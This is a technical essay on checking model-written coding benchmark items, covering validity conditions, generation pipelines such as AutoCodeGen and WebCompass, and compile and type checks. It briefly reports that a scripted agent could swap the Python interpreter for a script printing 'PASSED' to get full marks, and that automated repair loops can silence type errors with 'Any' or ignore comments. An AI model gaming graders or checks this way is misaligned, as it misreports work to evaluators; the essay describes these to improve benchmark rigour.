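# Validating LLM-generated coding benchmark items with compilation, linting, type and test checks, and what those checks do not guarantee

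## What a coding benchmark item consists of and when it is valid

A coding benchmark is a collection of programming tasks that researchers use to measure and compare language models. The tasks range from writing one short function to repairing code inside a large existing codebase, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. People wrote the early benchmarks, but language models write many of the newer ones. Automatic pipelines then check the generated tasks by compiling and running the code and discarding whatever fails. Whether these checks are enough depends on what makes a task valid.

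An *item* is a task together with everything needed to grade it, and it has four parts. The *description* is all the information about the task that the model under test receives. The *reference solution* is the program or patch that the item's creators treat as correct (some benchmarks call it the "gold patch"). The *tests* run a submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its output with an expected result. The *environment* is the setup in which the program and tests run: the language version, the libraries, any data files, and the script that starts the tests and reads the outcome. *BenchEvolver* (2026), which presents a system for turning old programming problems into harder ones, uses the same four parts, defining an item as a tuple of statement, reference code, hidden tests and execution harness. Items for agents, meaning models that run commands and edit files over many steps,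 have a more complex environment. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) lists files, dependencies and tools among the components of such items.

A complete item can fit in a few lines. In the one below, the description consists of the sentence "Return the list without duplicates." plus the function's signature, which fixes its name and its input and output types. The environment is Python 3.9 or later with no extra libraries. This is the reference solution:

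```python
def dedupe(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return sorted({x for x in items if x})
```

And these are the tests:

```python
assert dedupe([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3]
assert dedupe([0, 0, 2]) == [2]
```

The curly braces build a set, which keeps one copy of each value, and `sorted` turns that set into a list in ascending order. The reference solution passes both tests, but the item has two serious defects. It will be the example for every check that follows.

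### Grading by hidden tests

To grade a model, the benchmark's operator gives it the description, puts the program it writes where the reference solution would go, and runs the tests, which the model usually doesn't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this process for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Some of each item's tests fail on the old code and pass once a programmer has fixed the issue. Others pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch submissions that break something else. A submission counts as correct only if it passes every test.

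Some benchmarks show the model some of the tests and grade it on the rest. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) divides the 1,697 test functions for its 185 Python tasks into 799 public and 898 hidden ones. The model is given the public tests, gets one chance to repair a program that fails them, and is graded only on the hidden tests.

The hidden tests matter because a program can pass the tests its author has seen and still be wrong. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a small Claude model wrote solutions to short Python problems while seeing only part of each test suite. The experiment produced 910 programs that passed both the visible and the hidden tests, and 110 that passed only the visible ones. The paper calls the 910 "correct" but notes that this is "not a guarantee that the program meets its specification", since a hidden suite can be incomplete or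 wrong.

### Why models write items

Good items take a lot of work to write by hand. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, reports that some tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours of combined work. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that reduces this work by generating web-server tasks with tests and simulated attacks. Each new task costs under $4 in model fees and takes under two hours to generate, and the human work falls from three hours of construction to fifteen minutes of checking.

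Items also become less useful over time. When models solve nearly all of them, scores no longer distinguish between the models, and *BenchEvolver* reports that frontier models already averaged above 90% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Public items also leak into training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix, or verbatim details of the description, for at least some SWE-bench Verified items. A pipeline can generate replacements faster than items lose their usefulness in either way.

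The remaining reason to generate items with models is language coverage. Most hand-written benchmarks concentrate on Python, and covering Racket, Elixir and Julia equally well would require finding competent authors for each. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used models to write 3,920 items in 20 languages, just under 200 per language, with no manual annotation. Its pipeline starts from code snippets in public GitHub repositories, so although the items are newly worded, their substance may not be new enough to support the freshness argument.

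Bercovich thinks the trade is bad. According to Bercovich, when a task has a full page of precise requirements, a model has usually written them and nobody has checked the details. *Good Benchmarks* recommends fewer and better tasks.

### The validity condition

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired a widely used benchmark of large repository tasks and needed a criterion for when an item was sound. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. In symbols, take a description *d*, tests *T* and an environment *E*. The item is valid when, for every program *p*,

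*T* accepts *p* in *E* ⟺ *p* satisfies *d*.

"Accepts" means that all the tests in *T* pass when *p* runs in *E*. Write *C* for the set of programs that satisfy the description and *A* for the set that the tests accept. Validity is then the equation *A* = *C*, and it can fail in two ways:

- A *false pass* is a program in *A* but outside *C*: a wrong solution that the tests accept.
- A *false fail* is a program in *C* but outside *A*: a correct solution that the tests reject.

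The condition does not mention the reference solution. That solution should belong to both sets, and if it does, it proves that the task is possible. But one program cannot show that the condition holds for every program anyone might submit.

A benchmark item includes its environment, because the same program and tests can produce different verdicts on different machines. Dan and colleagues found an item whose container lacked a piece of security software, so one test never ran. The grading script counted the skipped test as a failure, which meant no patch could pass. They also showed that under the benchmark's original grading setup, a scripted agent could replace the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without editing a source file.

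Most benchmark papers, including *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, use "false positive" for a wrong program that passes because there are too few tests. Software testers use it for the opposite error. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), by Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, treats a test raising an alarm as the positive event, so a false positive is a test that fails when it should have passed. The terms "false pass" and "false fail" avoid this confusion.

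A false fail denies a model credit for correct work. A false pass gives credit for incorrect work, and it does further harm when a solver is allowed many attempts and stops at the first one the tests accept, because it may stop at a wrong program. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on rebuilding old software with coding agents, makes this point about repeated attempts. Of the 28 grading defects its audit found, 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted incorrect work.

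### Why false passes are harder to rule out

Older testing theory explains a difference between the two errors. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) separates a test's input from its *oracle*, which is whatever decides the expected result. An oracle is *complete* on a test if it passes every program that behaves correctly on that test, and *sound* if it passes only such programs.

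If every oracle in *T* is complete, false fails cannot occur, because a program that satisfies *d* behaves correctly on every input and so passes every test. Sound oracles guarantee only that a program that passes *T* behaves correctly on the inputs in *T*. It may still behave incorrectly on other inputs. False passes can therefore come from an unsound oracle or a missing test, and missing tests are hard to count.

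Real oracles can reject acceptable programs and pass faulty ones. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that requires exactly 1⅓ and rejects a program that returns 1.3334, even though the rounding is acceptable in that application. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs will miss errors in the others.

Harman and colleagues argue that neither false passes nor false fails can be eliminated entirely, because exhaustive testing is impossible and whether a failure is justified is undecidable in general. Strict validity is therefore a target, and in practice a benchmark builder can hope for evidence that few false passes and false fails remain.

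The condition above does not cover whether solving the item takes the skill the benchmark claims to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this *task validity* and distinguishes it from *outcome validity*, the match between a positive grade and real success. The condition is a form of outcome validity. The paper's example is an airline customer-service benchmark that includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns nothing is graded as successful on those requests, and it scored 38% overall.

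### Well posed and answerable

The phrase "*p* satisfies *d*" assumes that the description settles which programs are correct. An item whose description does this is *well posed*. In Bercovich's practical version of this idea, two experts read the description and each writes a program to check solutions. If the description is good enough, any solution that passes one checker also passes the other.

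No task description can state everything, so the standard for a sufficient one has to allow for ordinary inference. Bercovich mentions a model acting as judge that called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person is shorter than three metres. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sensibly counts a description as underspecified only if it omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer. Reviewers in that work used investigator agents with access to the surrounding code, since repository conventions often clarify what the description leaves vague.

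An item is *answerable* when a correct solution, written from the description alone, can pass it. This is separate from being well posed. The description "Return the largest number in the list" does not specify what to return for an empty list, so strictly it is not well posed, but if the tests never supply an empty list, any competent programmer will pass. The description "Return each value once, in order of first appearance" is clear, but if a test requires `[1, 3]` for the input `[3, 1, 3]`, no program that follows the description can pass, because the correct output is `[3, 1]`.

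An item can have a clear description and a test suite that can be passed and still be invalid, because weak tests may accept any number of incorrect solutions. Even a valid item may have a description that does not express what its author wanted. Staats and colleagues define correctness against the true requirements, which may differ from the written ones. The written description is the fairer standard for a benchmark because the model has nothing else to go on, but as Bercovich warns, an instruction can be well specified and still wrong.

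### The two defects in dedupe

Three programs are enough to show what is wrong with the `dedupe` item: one that keeps the values in their original order, one that sorts them, and the reference solution.

| Program body | Result for `[3, 1, 3]` | Result for `[0, 0, 2]` | Satisfies the description? | Verdict of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` | `[3, 1]` | `[0, 2]` | Yes | Reject (false fail) |
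| `sorted(set(items))` | `[1, 3]` | `[0, 2]` | Yes, if order is free | Reject (false fail) |
| `sorted({x for x in items if x})` | `[1, 3]` | `[2]` | No | Accept (false pass) |

One defect is that the tests require ascending order but the description doesn't specify it. A programmer who keeps the original order, which is at least as natural a reading, fails on `[3, 1, 3]`, so the item is not well posed. Its author could add "in ascending order" to the description or change the test to ignore order.

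The other defect is that the condition `if x` drops every zero from the list, because Python treats 0 as false. No reading of "without duplicates" permits that. The expected value `[2]` contains the same mistake, the kind of error that occurs when someone copies expected values from the reference solution's output. Every correct program returns a list containing 0 and fails, so the item is not answerable either, and adding "in ascending order" would not fix that.

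### Where defects sit and which checks look for them

The `dedupe` defects sit in different places, and sorting defects by place helps to show which check could find them.

- The description can be ambiguous, silent on something that matters, or simply wrong.
- The reference solution can compute the wrong thing, as `if x` does.
- The tests can be too weak to reject wrong programs, too strict about details the description leaves open, or mistaken about the expected result.
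- The environment can decide the grade by itself. On Python 3.8 the annotation `list[int]` raises an error, so even a perfect `dedupe` with the prescribed signature would crash.
- The match between the parts can fail while each part looks reasonable alone. The sorted order is a case of this. So is an incident in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, where three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference solution, which contained a scale factor the specification had never defined.

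Such defects are common even in benchmarks that people wrote or curated. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro is broken, and Siddeeq and colleagues found at least one defect in 87 of 138 draft tasks of their own.

The available checks differ in which parts of an item they examine:

- Compiling and type-checking find malformed code and mismatched types without running the program.
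- Linting and security scanning search the code for patterns that often signal mistakes or vulnerabilities.
- Running the reference solution against its own tests shows whether the two agree in the given environment.
- Running deliberately bad programs, such as an empty stub or a copy of the reference solution with one small change, shows whether the tests reject anything.
- Comparing the description with the tests can reveal requirements that appear in only one of them.
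- Comparing several models' answers, and how often they pass, can point to items that deserve a closer look.
- Blind re-implementation, in which someone solves the item from the description alone, tests whether it is answerable.

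## How an automatic pipeline writes and filters items

AutoCodeGen, a pipeline Tencent published in August 2025, produced AutoCodeBench, the model-written benchmark in 20 languages. Chou and colleagues describe every step and print large parts of the prompts. The pipeline produces the solution first, then the tests, and the task description last, whereas a person writing an exercise normally decides on the task, solves it and then tests the solution.

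### The solution and its tests

The GitHub snippets come from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code. A snippet may be a function, a class or a whole file. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, rewrites each snippet as a self-contained program. Its instructions are to remove plots, file access and unused functions, simulate any outside system the code depends on, make trivial code harder, and simplify sprawling code. The program then runs in a *sandbox*, here an isolated container with the right compiler or interpreter.

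The pipeline uses real snippets to make the items varied and practical. They offer only limited assurance of correctness because, after so much rewriting, the new program may share little with the original working code.

In the same response, the model writes two functions that call the solution on fixed inputs and print the results. One holds at most three ordinary cases, which later appear in the description as public examples. The other holds seven or more cases, including empty, extreme and abnormal inputs, which become the private tests. Neither function contains an expected output. The sandbox runs both functions and records the printed results.

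Another call to DeepSeek-V3 turns the inputs and recorded outputs into assertions. Its prompt forbids adding or changing cases and recommends a tolerance for decimal numbers whose last digits may differ between machines. Finally, the sandbox runs the solution against the finished tests. This run fails if the model has miscopied an output.

A pipeline like this could easily have produced the `dedupe` item. Suppose the first call writes the faulty solution, with `[3, 1, 3]` as an ordinary case and `[0, 0, 2]` as an edge case. The sandbox records the outputs `[1, 3]` and `[2]`, and the next call turns them into the same two assertions as before. The final run has to pass because the expected outputs come from the solution itself.

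### The description

The description comes from one more call to DeepSeek-V3, which receives the commented solution and both sets of tests. Chou and colleagues found that models writing descriptions often left out something essential, such as the name of the function that the tests call. They therefore set six rules. A description must:

- state the programming language;
- explain the task precisely and without ambiguity;
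- name every function and class that the tests use;
- define the types and value ranges of inputs and outputs;
- include the public tests, copied verbatim, as examples;
- give no hints about the solution.

Only six languages go through all these steps directly: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. Chou and colleagues judged the available code for the other fourteen too scarce and too uniform, so a model translates spare items from the first six. For example, Python items become Racket or Julia, Java items become Kotlin or Scala, and C++ items become Rust. The model translates the description, solution and tests together. The published prompt for PHP asks for suitable "crates", which is Rust's word for packages, so someone probably adapted it from a Rust version and missed that word.

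### What the order protects against

Running the solution to get the expected outputs prevents errors that a model could make by predicting them. A model that writes a complete test has to work out the expected result itself, and models tend to get this wrong on the difficult problems that a hard benchmark needs. Chou and colleagues contrast their method with earlier pipelines that rely on a model to write the whole test function.

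Chou and colleagues concede that human annotators usually fix the input and output format first, but they give an example to show why a model might write the description after the tests. For a function that adds two numbers, the model describes adding non-negative integers if the test inputs are all non-negative integers, and adding floating-point numbers if they include 4.243 and −0.45. Because the model fits the description to the tests, the tests are unlikely to contain inputs that the description rules out. The public test cases also already exist, so they can serve as examples.

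These examples would help with one of the two defects in `dedupe`. A solver who sees that `[3, 1, 3]` gives `[1, 3]` can guess that the result should be in ascending order. The examples would not reveal the missing zeros, because the prompt for the public cases includes an instruction to avoid edge cases, and `[0, 0, 2]` would stay among the private tests.

Writing the description last also changes what counts as a mistake in the solution, because the description is based on existing code instead of setting a standard that the code can fail to meet. If the model accurately describes the effect of `if x`, as in "return the distinct non-zero values in ascending order", the item is valid, though a little odd. If it describes only the code's apparent purpose, as in "return the list without duplicates", the item is broken. The prompt presents the code as correct, which does little to make the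 model check for a discrepancy. The typical failure of this design should therefore be an incomplete description, which is what human reviewers later found.

The prompt's rules make it harder to write a complete description. They require a concise text with no unnecessary details, no solution hints and no test cases beyond the public ones. Suppose a solution returns the string "Error: empty input" for an empty list. A solver needs to know that exact string to pass, but the model writing the description could easily omit it as an unnecessary detail or as part of a private test.

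### Three filters

Items that get this far run correctly against their own tests. Three filters then decide which of them enter the benchmark.

**Difficulty.** DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a weaker coding model, attempts each item ten times, and the pipeline discards any item the model solves every time. This removes about a quarter of the Python items and keeps out tasks too easy to distinguish strong models. The filter has no upper limit on difficulty, so an item the model never solves stays in whether it is hard or broken. `dedupe` would pass this filter and appear maximally difficult, since every correct program fails its tests.

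**Quality.** DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, acts as a critic. It reads the description alongside the tests and, on the assumption that the description is entirely correct, judges whether the tests are consistent with it. Chou and colleagues list seven questions:

- Do the names and signatures in the tests match the description?
- Do any tests involve randomness, or give results that nobody could reproduce?
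- Do the tests aim at the stated purpose of the task?
- Do they handle numerical precision properly?
- Does any exception handling make a test meaningless?
- Do they check requirements that the description does not contain?
- Are they comprehensive?

The critic is the stage most likely to catch `dedupe` because no other filter compares "without duplicates" with the expected result of `[2]` for `[0, 0, 2]`. A careful reader who makes that comparison will see that something is wrong. However, this check depends entirely on how well one model reads, and that model comes from the same family as the one that wrote the item.

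The printed prompt also differs from the list. Its eight rules include a check that the test can execute and a catch-all for other defects, but none covers comprehensiveness, so a critic following them might never look for weak tests. The rule against requirements missing from the description makes an exception for "reasonable edge cases", which could lead the critic to accept a test that demands the exact string "Error: empty input".

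DeepSeek-V3 assigns each item a category, such as string processing or network programming, and the pipeline draws from the categories in turn. This stops one kind of task from dominating the benchmark, but it does not affect whether an item is correct.

The finished benchmark has 3,920 items and 37,777 test cases, an average of 9.6 per item. The weaker model had failed all ten attempts on 2,428 of the items.

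### What the 87.6% measures

Chou and colleagues hired six professional annotators to review items in the six directly generated languages. The annotators judged 87.6% of the items valid, which means they found about one in eight defective even though all had passed every automatic stage. The valid share ranged from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell.

The six languages account for 1,133 items. The figure does not cover the other 2,787 items, or 71% of the benchmark, which are translations. These went through the same filters, but a model can also introduce errors when translating.

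The annotators' screen showed the description, the test function, and a review by DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning and its verdict on each rule. The same model had already served as the critic, and Chou and colleagues print a single prompt for both jobs. Since the model had already passed the item as critic, its review was presumably favourable in most cases, which probably raised the rate of "yes" answers. A second group of annotators working without the review would have shown by how much.

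Their instructions narrowed the task further by requiring them to assume that the description was completely correct and to accept tests that missed some boundary cases. They then gave each item a single yes or no.

A "no" under these conditions is fairly strong evidence of a defect, because an experienced programmer has rejected an item that a model had approved. A "yes" means only that the programmer saw no conflict between the tests and the description. The tests may still accept a wrong solution, since the annotators were told to let gaps in coverage pass, and the description may still be ambiguous or not make sense. As an estimate of how many items meet the validity condition, 87.6% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

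The most common defect was an incomplete description. Annotators had to assume that descriptions were correct, but they could still identify an omission when a test required something the description never mentioned. Some tests used class or function names that the description did not give, despite the rule about names. Others required specific English text in an edge case. Chou and colleagues noticed similar problems in BigCodeBench, which people had annotated by hand, so incomplete descriptions are not unique to automatic pipelines.

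A yes/no label also doesn't show how a defect affects grades. Siddeeq and colleagues measured this effect in an audit of their benchmark. They graded 1,890 model-written programs twice, once with the pre-audit tests and once with the repaired tests. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%). Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate hardly changed.

For AutoCodeBench, the closest thing to such a measurement is an analysis in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper. Chou and colleagues took the 1,745 items failed by Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-scoring model in their evaluation, and used a newer DeepSeek model to explain each failure. It attributed 538 failures to the description or the tests. That is 13.7% of the whole benchmark, close to the annotators' 12.4%, but the two figures measure different things because the DeepSeek model covered all twenty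 languages and examined only failures. It therefore could not find items whose weak tests had let a wrong answer from Opus pass.

If the judge was right, flaws in the benchmark caused 538 of the model's 1,745 apparent failures, or almost a third. Without those items, its score rises from about 55% to 64.3%. The problem grows as models improve, because a better model solves more of the sound items but still fails the unanswerable ones, which then make up a larger share of its failures.

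Chou and colleagues acknowledge in the same version that they cannot fully ensure the quality of the descriptions or the completeness of the tests, and they propose further rounds of checking by stronger models. The published benchmark kept all 3,920 items, but a successor, *AutoCodeBench-V2*, has 1,000 problems refined with the help of leading proprietary models and the sandbox. An update in February 2026 fixed several bugs in *V2*, and all models' scores rose, which suggests that the bugs had caused correct solutions to fail.

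### A pipeline that ends with people

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,526 web-development tasks in which a model builds, edits or repairs a website. Models do much of the writing, and human reviewers come at the end of the process. For repair tasks, the pipeline starts from a working site, a model introduces a defect such as overlapping text or a dead button, and the solver has to restore the page.

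This reversal is more reliable than AutoCodeGen's because the correct answer existed before the task and people had looked at it. Lei and colleagues chose 50 sites by hand from 81 that had scored at least nine out of ten in a model's code review, then extended each into a multi-page version. AutoCodeGen's solutions are new code, and its pipeline does not require anyone to read them.

Many of the user requests that Lei and colleagues collected for the website-building tasks were also too vague to grade automatically, because nobody could tell whether an unexpected result was a misunderstanding or a clever idea. So they had a model act as a product manager and expand each vague request into a design document covering content, interactions and appearance.

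Every item then goes through quality control in three layers. The automated validators come first:

- The website's code must compile and render in a browser without fatal errors.
- For editing and repair tasks, the reference patch must apply cleanly to the starting code.
- For repair tasks, the recorded fix must be the exact inverse of the edit that introduced the defect.

The inverse check establishes that the reference fix restores the original page. Lei and colleagues write that it guarantees a unique solution, which is true of the recorded text but not of the task. If one element covers another, for example, a developer can change the stacking order, move an element or resize it, and any of these may be a good repair.

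A language model then screens the items over several rounds. It checks screenshots for blank regions, missing images or broken layouts. For editing and repair tasks, it also checks that the instructions are unambiguous, match the code changes and do not reveal how to implement them.

Finally, expert reviewers examine every item. They verify:

- that the description is correct and complete;
- that the screenshots and videos are of good quality;
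- that the difficulty label is appropriate;
- that the requirements match the reference patch.

An item that fails on any of these points is revised or discarded. The WebCompass reviewers had to question each item's description, and their decisions changed what was released. Tencent's annotators instead estimated the quality of a finished benchmark and assumed its descriptions were correct. Reviewing items as WebCompass did takes expert time on every item. For AutoCodeBench, it would require reviewers fluent in all twenty languages, and Chou and colleagues say their annotators needed a model's help because the benchmark covers so many languages and subjects.

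This kind of human review does not produce an error rate, because reviewers discard the bad items they notice without measuring how many they missed. Estimating that would require a second, independent review of a sample. The four criteria also do not cover part of the grading. For website-building tasks, a model writes the grading checklist when it evaluates a submission, and an agent then tries out the site in a browser. Lei and colleagues tested their automatic judge separately on 200 samples, and its scores correlated with human scores at between 0.93 and 0.96. This is good evidence for the judge's scores in general, but a few items could still be badly graded.

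The table sets out what each stage of the two pipelines inspects.

| Pipeline | Stage | Artifact inspected | What the stage removes or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeGen | First sandbox run | Reference solution | Code that does not run |
| AutoCodeGen | Final sandbox run | Reference solution and finished tests | Items whose solution fails its own tests |
| AutoCodeGen | Difficulty filter | Ten programs by a weaker model, graded by the tests | Items solved ten times out of ten |
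| AutoCodeGen | Critic | Description and tests | Items whose tests do not fit the description |
| AutoCodeGen | Diversity sampling | Category label | Surplus items in crowded categories |
| AutoCodeGen | Annotators | Description, tests and a model's review | Nothing removed; 87.6% judged valid |
| WebCompass | Automated validators | Website code, reference patches and recorded fixes | Sites that do not render, patches that do not apply, fixes that do not undo the defect |
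| WebCompass | Model screening | Screenshots, instructions and code changes | Damaged images; unclear, revealing or inconsistent instructions |
| WebCompass | Expert review | Descriptions, images and videos, difficulty labels, reference patches | Items that fail any criterion, unless revised |

AutoCodeGen's filters compare the description with the reference solution only through the tests. The sandbox checks the solution against the tests, and the critic checks the tests against the description, so these filters can catch a mismatch between description and solution only on inputs that the tests use. An average item has fewer than ten test cases, so its description can easily specify behavior that no test covers.

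## Compiling and type-checking the code

AutoCodeGen's sandbox must build a reference solution in Java or Rust before running it, and some programs fail at this step. Building and type-checking are *static checks*, which inspect code without running it. They examine the reference solution, the tests and the environment but not the description, so a program can pass all of them and still not do what the description specifies.

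### What each tool verifies

A *parser* checks the program text against the language's grammar. It rejects an unclosed bracket or a misplaced indent, but it doesn't check whether the names in the program refer to anything.

A *compiler* translates the parsed program into instructions that a real or virtual machine can execute. In Java and Rust, the compiler also matches every name to a declaration, so it rejects calls to undeclared functions.

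A *linker* joins separately compiled files and libraries into one program. A C++ file can declare and call a function that another file is supposed to define. If the definition is missing, each file still compiles, and only the linker reports the error. *Build tools* such as Make, CMake and Rust's Cargo run the compiler and linker in the right order, and some also fetch the packages a project lists. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of numerical routines for three kinds of hardware, builds each model-written routine together with the test harness. Its build failures come from syntax errors, calls to functions that don't exist, and missing dependencies.

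A *type checker* verifies that each value fits the place where the program uses it. For example, it rejects a string passed to a function that expects a list of integers. Java and Rust compilers include a type checker, while Python programmers can run one as a separate tool.

Type-checking finds far more errors than parsing does. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six open-weight models write TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type-check failures, which here include undeclared names, and the other 6% were syntax errors.

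### Why a successful build means more in some languages

Python compiles source code into an intermediate form called bytecode, and this step checks little beyond the grammar. If the body of `dedupe` were `return sorted(unique(items))` and no function called `unique` existed, Python would still compile and import the file, and the error would appear only when a test called `dedupe`. A Java or Rust compiler would reject the equivalent program. A Python file that imports a missing package also compiles, because Python looks for imported packages only at run time.

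Optional type checkers give dynamically typed languages some of the checking that compilers do for statically typed ones. The two best known for Python are mypy and Pyright. *Navigating the Python Type Jungle* (2025) describes mypy as relying heavily on developers' annotations, such as `items: list[int]`. By default, mypy skips the body of a function that has no annotations. Pyright tries to infer the missing types. The TypeScript compiler can type-check JavaScript, but by default it outputs runnable JavaScript even when it finds type errors. A pipeline therefore has to check the reported errors, because an output file doesn't show that the code passed type-checking.

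Rust's compiler is among the stricter ones. Besides checking types, it tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) attributes 16.7% of the Rust compile errors in model-written code to these ownership and lifetime rules. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), only 56 of 240 programs compiled. *PROBE* (2026), which compares five languages, found that Rust had the most programs that failed to compile and the fewest that failed their tests, because so many never reached the tests. A low rate of test failures in a strict language can therefore result from the compiler rejecting programs before they are tested.

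### Gaps in a type check

Python's `Any` type is compatible with every other type, so a checker accepts whatever the program does with an `Any` value. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), which studies models that add type annotations to Python code, counts uses of `Any` alongside type errors because a model can reduce its error count by writing `Any` more often. Programmers can also silence individual errors with a comment such as `# type: ignore`.

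Pipelines that repair code automatically may be especially prone to this problem. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a model annotates a program, mypy checks it, and the model retries with any errors mypy reports. With GPT-4o-mini, 65.9% of programs passed mypy, and with three newer models about 88.6% did. Such a loop accepts any change that makes the errors disappear, including a vaguer annotation.

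Library calls are a bigger gap in type checking, because a checker can verify them only if it has type information for the library, and many Python developers provide none. *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025) cites a survey of 9,655 Python projects in which about 7% used type annotations. Separate files called *stubs* can supply the missing types, but those types are sometimes too imprecise to help.

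In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) measured how much mypy and Pyright miss. They ran both checkers, with stubs, on six models' answers to three benchmarks that require libraries. On GPT-4's answers to DS-1000, a data-science benchmark, Pyright flagged 62% of the faulty programs and mypy flagged 23%. On BigCodeBench, which uses many more libraries, Pyright flagged 20% and mypy 9%.

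Better tools could close only part of this gap. Miranda-Pena and colleagues read 600 failures that looked like invented library features and judged that a static tool could plausibly catch 77% of those from DS-1000 but only 48.5% of those from BigCodeBench. About a third of the BigCodeBench failures came from vague prompts, and inspecting the code can't reveal what a prompt left out.

### Defects this stage catches in items

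**Syntax errors.** Models sometimes stop before they finish a file, as in this test:

```python
def test_edge_cases():
    assert dedupe([0, 0, 2]) == [
```

Any Python parser rejects incorrectly indented code. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), indentation errors made up 11.3% of the 151 errors found in model-written test suites. All of the indentation errors came from one tool, largely because it left tests incomplete.

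**Invented functions and packages.** This solution calls a function that sounds plausible, but Python's `itertools` module doesn't contain it:

```python
import itertools

def dedupe(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return list(itertools.unique(items))
```

The file compiles to bytecode, but mypy and Pyright both report the missing function.

Models also invent whole packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites a study of 16 models in which 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. An invented package normally fails to install, but a successful installation does not prove that a package is genuine. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models gave instructions for a JavaScript package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, which nobody had published. An attacker could register that name, and a pipeline would then install the attacker's code and record a successful build.

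**Mismatched signatures.** Here the test passes an argument that the solution doesn't accept:

```typescript
function dedupe(items: number[]): number[] {
  return Array.from(new Set(items));
}

console.assert(dedupe([3, 1, 3], "sorted").length === 2);
```

The TypeScript compiler reports that the call has one argument too many. Plain JavaScript ignores extra arguments, so the test would run and pass. The type check catches this mismatch only if the pipeline checks the solution and the tests together.

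**Missing dependencies.** This Rust solution uses a real package that offers a real `unique` method:

```rust
use itertools::Itertools;

pub fn dedupe(items: Vec<i64>) -> Vec<i64> {
    items.into_iter().unique().collect()
}
```

If the project's configuration file doesn't list `itertools`, the build fails. In C and C++, this defect is usually a failure to include a header, the file that declares a library's functions and types. According to *Unreliable in Practice?*, missing imports account for 56.6% of C++ compile errors and 35.5% of C compile errors. One of its examples uses the type `uint32_t` without including `<cstdint>`.

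Items for agents have dependencies that no compiler checks, such as a data file that a script reads. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks these statically. Before a resource-intensive sandbox run, it verifies that the environment provides or the solution produces every file the grading script needs.

Both the tests and the solutions need to be compiled. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 model-written unit tests, of which 90.0% compiled and 80.3% ran. A further 623 tests had expected values that contradicted the code under test, which a compiler cannot detect.

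### Code that builds and code that is right

The largest comparison across general-purpose languages is *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code* (Kharma, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to solve 200 tasks in each of four languages, which produced 4,000 programs. The prompts did not specify function signatures, so each program had its own interface and needed its own test file. Testing took more than 800 hours of human work. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the five models.

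| Language | Programs that built without errors | Average share of test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 99.5–100% | 88.5–92.1% |
| Java | 88.0–95.0% | 81.6–91.8% |
| C++ | 77.0–89.0% | 79.3–91.2% |
| C | 88.0–96.0% | 72.9–84.2% |

Subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake, because Kharma and colleagues fixed build errors before running the tests. The test score also gives partial credit. A program that passes eight cases out of ten scores 80%, although a benchmark would fail it. The share of fully correct programs therefore can't be higher than these scores and is probably lower.

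Python's build rate was near-perfect because the study only checked Python's syntax. The Python programs still failed about one test case in ten. For all five models, C code built more often than C++ code but scored lower on the tests, so ranking the two languages by build rate would reverse their order by test score.

The gap is much wider in specialised languages. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 of them, including Verilog for hardware design, Cypher for graph databases and Lean for mathematical proofs. A syntax check ran each answer through the language's own parser, compiler or similar tool, and a semantic check tested whether the answer did the task, using evidence such as a simulation, a query result or a completed proof. On average, 31.37% of answers passed the syntax check and 11.64% passed the semantic check, so only about a third of the answers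 that passed the syntax check were correct.

The averages combine different kinds of failure. In OpenQASM 3, a language for quantum circuits, almost no generated code passed the syntax check. Models did better at writing valid behaviour trees, XML files that tell a robot which actions to try and in what order. The control library often loaded these files, but only 0.73% described the intended behaviour. Language explained 77% of the variation in semantic pass rates, and model explained 8%.

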